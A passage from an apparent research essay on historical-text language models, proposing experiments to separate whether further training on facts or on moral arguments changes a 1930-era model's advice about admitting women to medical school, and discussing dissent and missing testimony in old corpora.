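summed over the centuries, so it does well by keeping up with changing opinion. In another challenge, the system scores better the closer it comes to the values of centuries it has not yet seen.

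This measures whether a system anticipates change, but not why the change happened. Parents may stop beating their children because they learn that it does no good, or because they start to give a child's pain more weight. Either reason could move the 19 numbers in the same direction. The scoring also treats closeness to later centuries as progress, even though opinion can get worse.

The same problem would affect the obvious experiment of continuing talkie's training on text from 1931 to 1950 to see whether it becomes fairer to women. The new text would contain reports of women who qualified as doctors, but also editorials praising them and letters from people who had come to think that daughters deserve what sons get. If talkie switched from recommending against admission to recommending it, its estimate of women's chances might have risen, or the weight it gives their interests, or both.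 It might also just be repeating opinions from the latest text it was trained on.

Yakura and colleagues suggest a more selective version, in which two copies of a 1930 model are trained further on text from the years towards 1950, one with text about the Second World War and one without. Comparing them would help show how the war changed the written record. But accounts of the war contain both casualty figures and condemnations, so the copy trained on them would still learn facts and evaluations together.

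### A proposed experiment: facts, arguments, both or neither

A cleaner design, proposed here and not a report of results, would divide the new text by content instead of date. Researchers would make four copies of a historical-text model and train each one further. The first would read only facts it lacked, such as women's completion rates. The second would read only moral arguments, such as the argument that a loss matters equally no matter who suffers it. The third would read both. The fourth would read the same amount of text about an irrelevant subject, such as bridges, to show whether further training alone changes a model's answers.

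Each of the three models that advise the medical school again scores admitting a woman by multiplying its estimate of her chance of finishing by the weight it gives to her interests. Suppose the facts raise any model's estimate to 0.8 and the arguments raise any model's weight to 1.

| Starting model | Neither | Facts only | Argument only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformed | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
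| Discounting | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mixed | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If a place has to be worth at least 0.5, the misinformed model changes its advice whenever it reads the facts, and the discounting model changes its advice whenever it reads the argument. The mixed model changes its advice only when it reads both. A researcher who tried the facts and the argument separately on the mixed model would wrongly conclude that neither made a difference. At a threshold of 0.3, either one would be enough to change the mixed model's advice.

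Real documents will not separate so neatly. A report that a woman "triumphed over" her examiners contains praise, and an argument for equal treatment usually assumes that the people concerned are alike in some respect. Other readers should therefore check the documents sentence by sentence. After training, the researchers should also test what each copy learned, using the forecast of how many students will qualify and the complaints about the dangerous laboratory. If the copy trained only on facts also gives the complaints more weight, that would suggest that knowledge can improve a model's values.

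Imitation is the most serious problem. A model trained on documents that say women should study medicine will tend to say so, whether or not it has followed any argument. The arguments used in training should therefore not mention women or medicine, so that the model has to apply the principle itself. Another copy could be trained on equally well-written arguments for the opposite principle, that losses matter more when they fall on people of high rank. If it moved just as far in the other direction, the model would be adopting whatever it was trained on most recently. Training would still be a way to change its values, but it would not show that the original model had lacked a good argument.

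The language of the documents also has to suit the model. Modern writers, whether people or AI systems, could unintentionally introduce modern assumptions. Using vocabulary from old sources, as Luo and colleagues did for their training answers, would reduce that risk, although old words can still express modern value judgments.

In 2025, Underwood and colleagues suggested, but did not run, a related experiment that would compare models trained with and without the works of a group of writers to find out how those writers affected opinions about marriage. Novels about marriage contain both observations and judgements, so the comparison would measure the writers' influence without showing which of the two was responsible.

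### Dissent already in the corpus

Historical training text may contain some of the arguments that seem to be missing from it. By the end of 1930, the United States had abolished slavery and given women the vote, so talkie's corpus should contain arguments for both changes and reports that they had happened. A model meant to represent a society that accepted slavery would need a much earlier cutoff, and its corpus would still include some opposition to slavery. Luo and colleagues' corpus, for example, includes British parliamentary debates from the nineteenth century, and members of Parliament argued about slavery for years before they voted in 1833 to abolish it in most of the empire. But the parliamentary debates make up only about 0.4 percent of the corpus.

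Dissenting texts can supply facts as well as arguments. One question in the test by Underwood and colleagues is how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. A colonial commission of 1882 thought his support had been decisive. An Indian nationalist historian replied in 1922 that Indians had taken the lead and founded a college long before Macaulay wrote about the subject. A model trained only on official reports would lack the fact about the college and give Indians too little credit.

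If a corpus contains such dissent and the model's answers don't reflect it, we cannot say that the model had no chance to learn better. Solomon's case is different because his village library had nothing by a woman on any abstract subject. But a model trained to predict text learns what people usually say. If old articles opposing women doctors outnumber those supporting them a hundred to one, the model's default answer may follow the majority without any weighing of the arguments.

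Researchers could test whether the model learned the minority view by asking it to write as a suffragist in 1912. They could then ask it for advice without assigning a role, once with no reminder and once after it rereads a suffragist article from its training corpus. If the advice changes after the reminder, the model had the consideration available but did not apply it. If the model argues the suffragist's case well but still gives women's careers little weight after rereading the article, indifference is a better explanation than ignorance. A poor performance as a suffragist would be harder to interpret, because a model of talkie's size may just be bad at playing roles.

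An old corpus may also contain the right principle but little testimony from the people that principle should protect. Several American states made it illegal to teach enslaved people to read, and most enslaved people left no written account of their lives. A model could learn from such texts that all men are equal, but also learn from slaveholders that the people they owned were content. Its approval of slavery would then rest partly on a false belief about what slavery was like, even though its training text already contained every argument it needed to reject slavery. Such a model should first be given the testimony of people who escaped.
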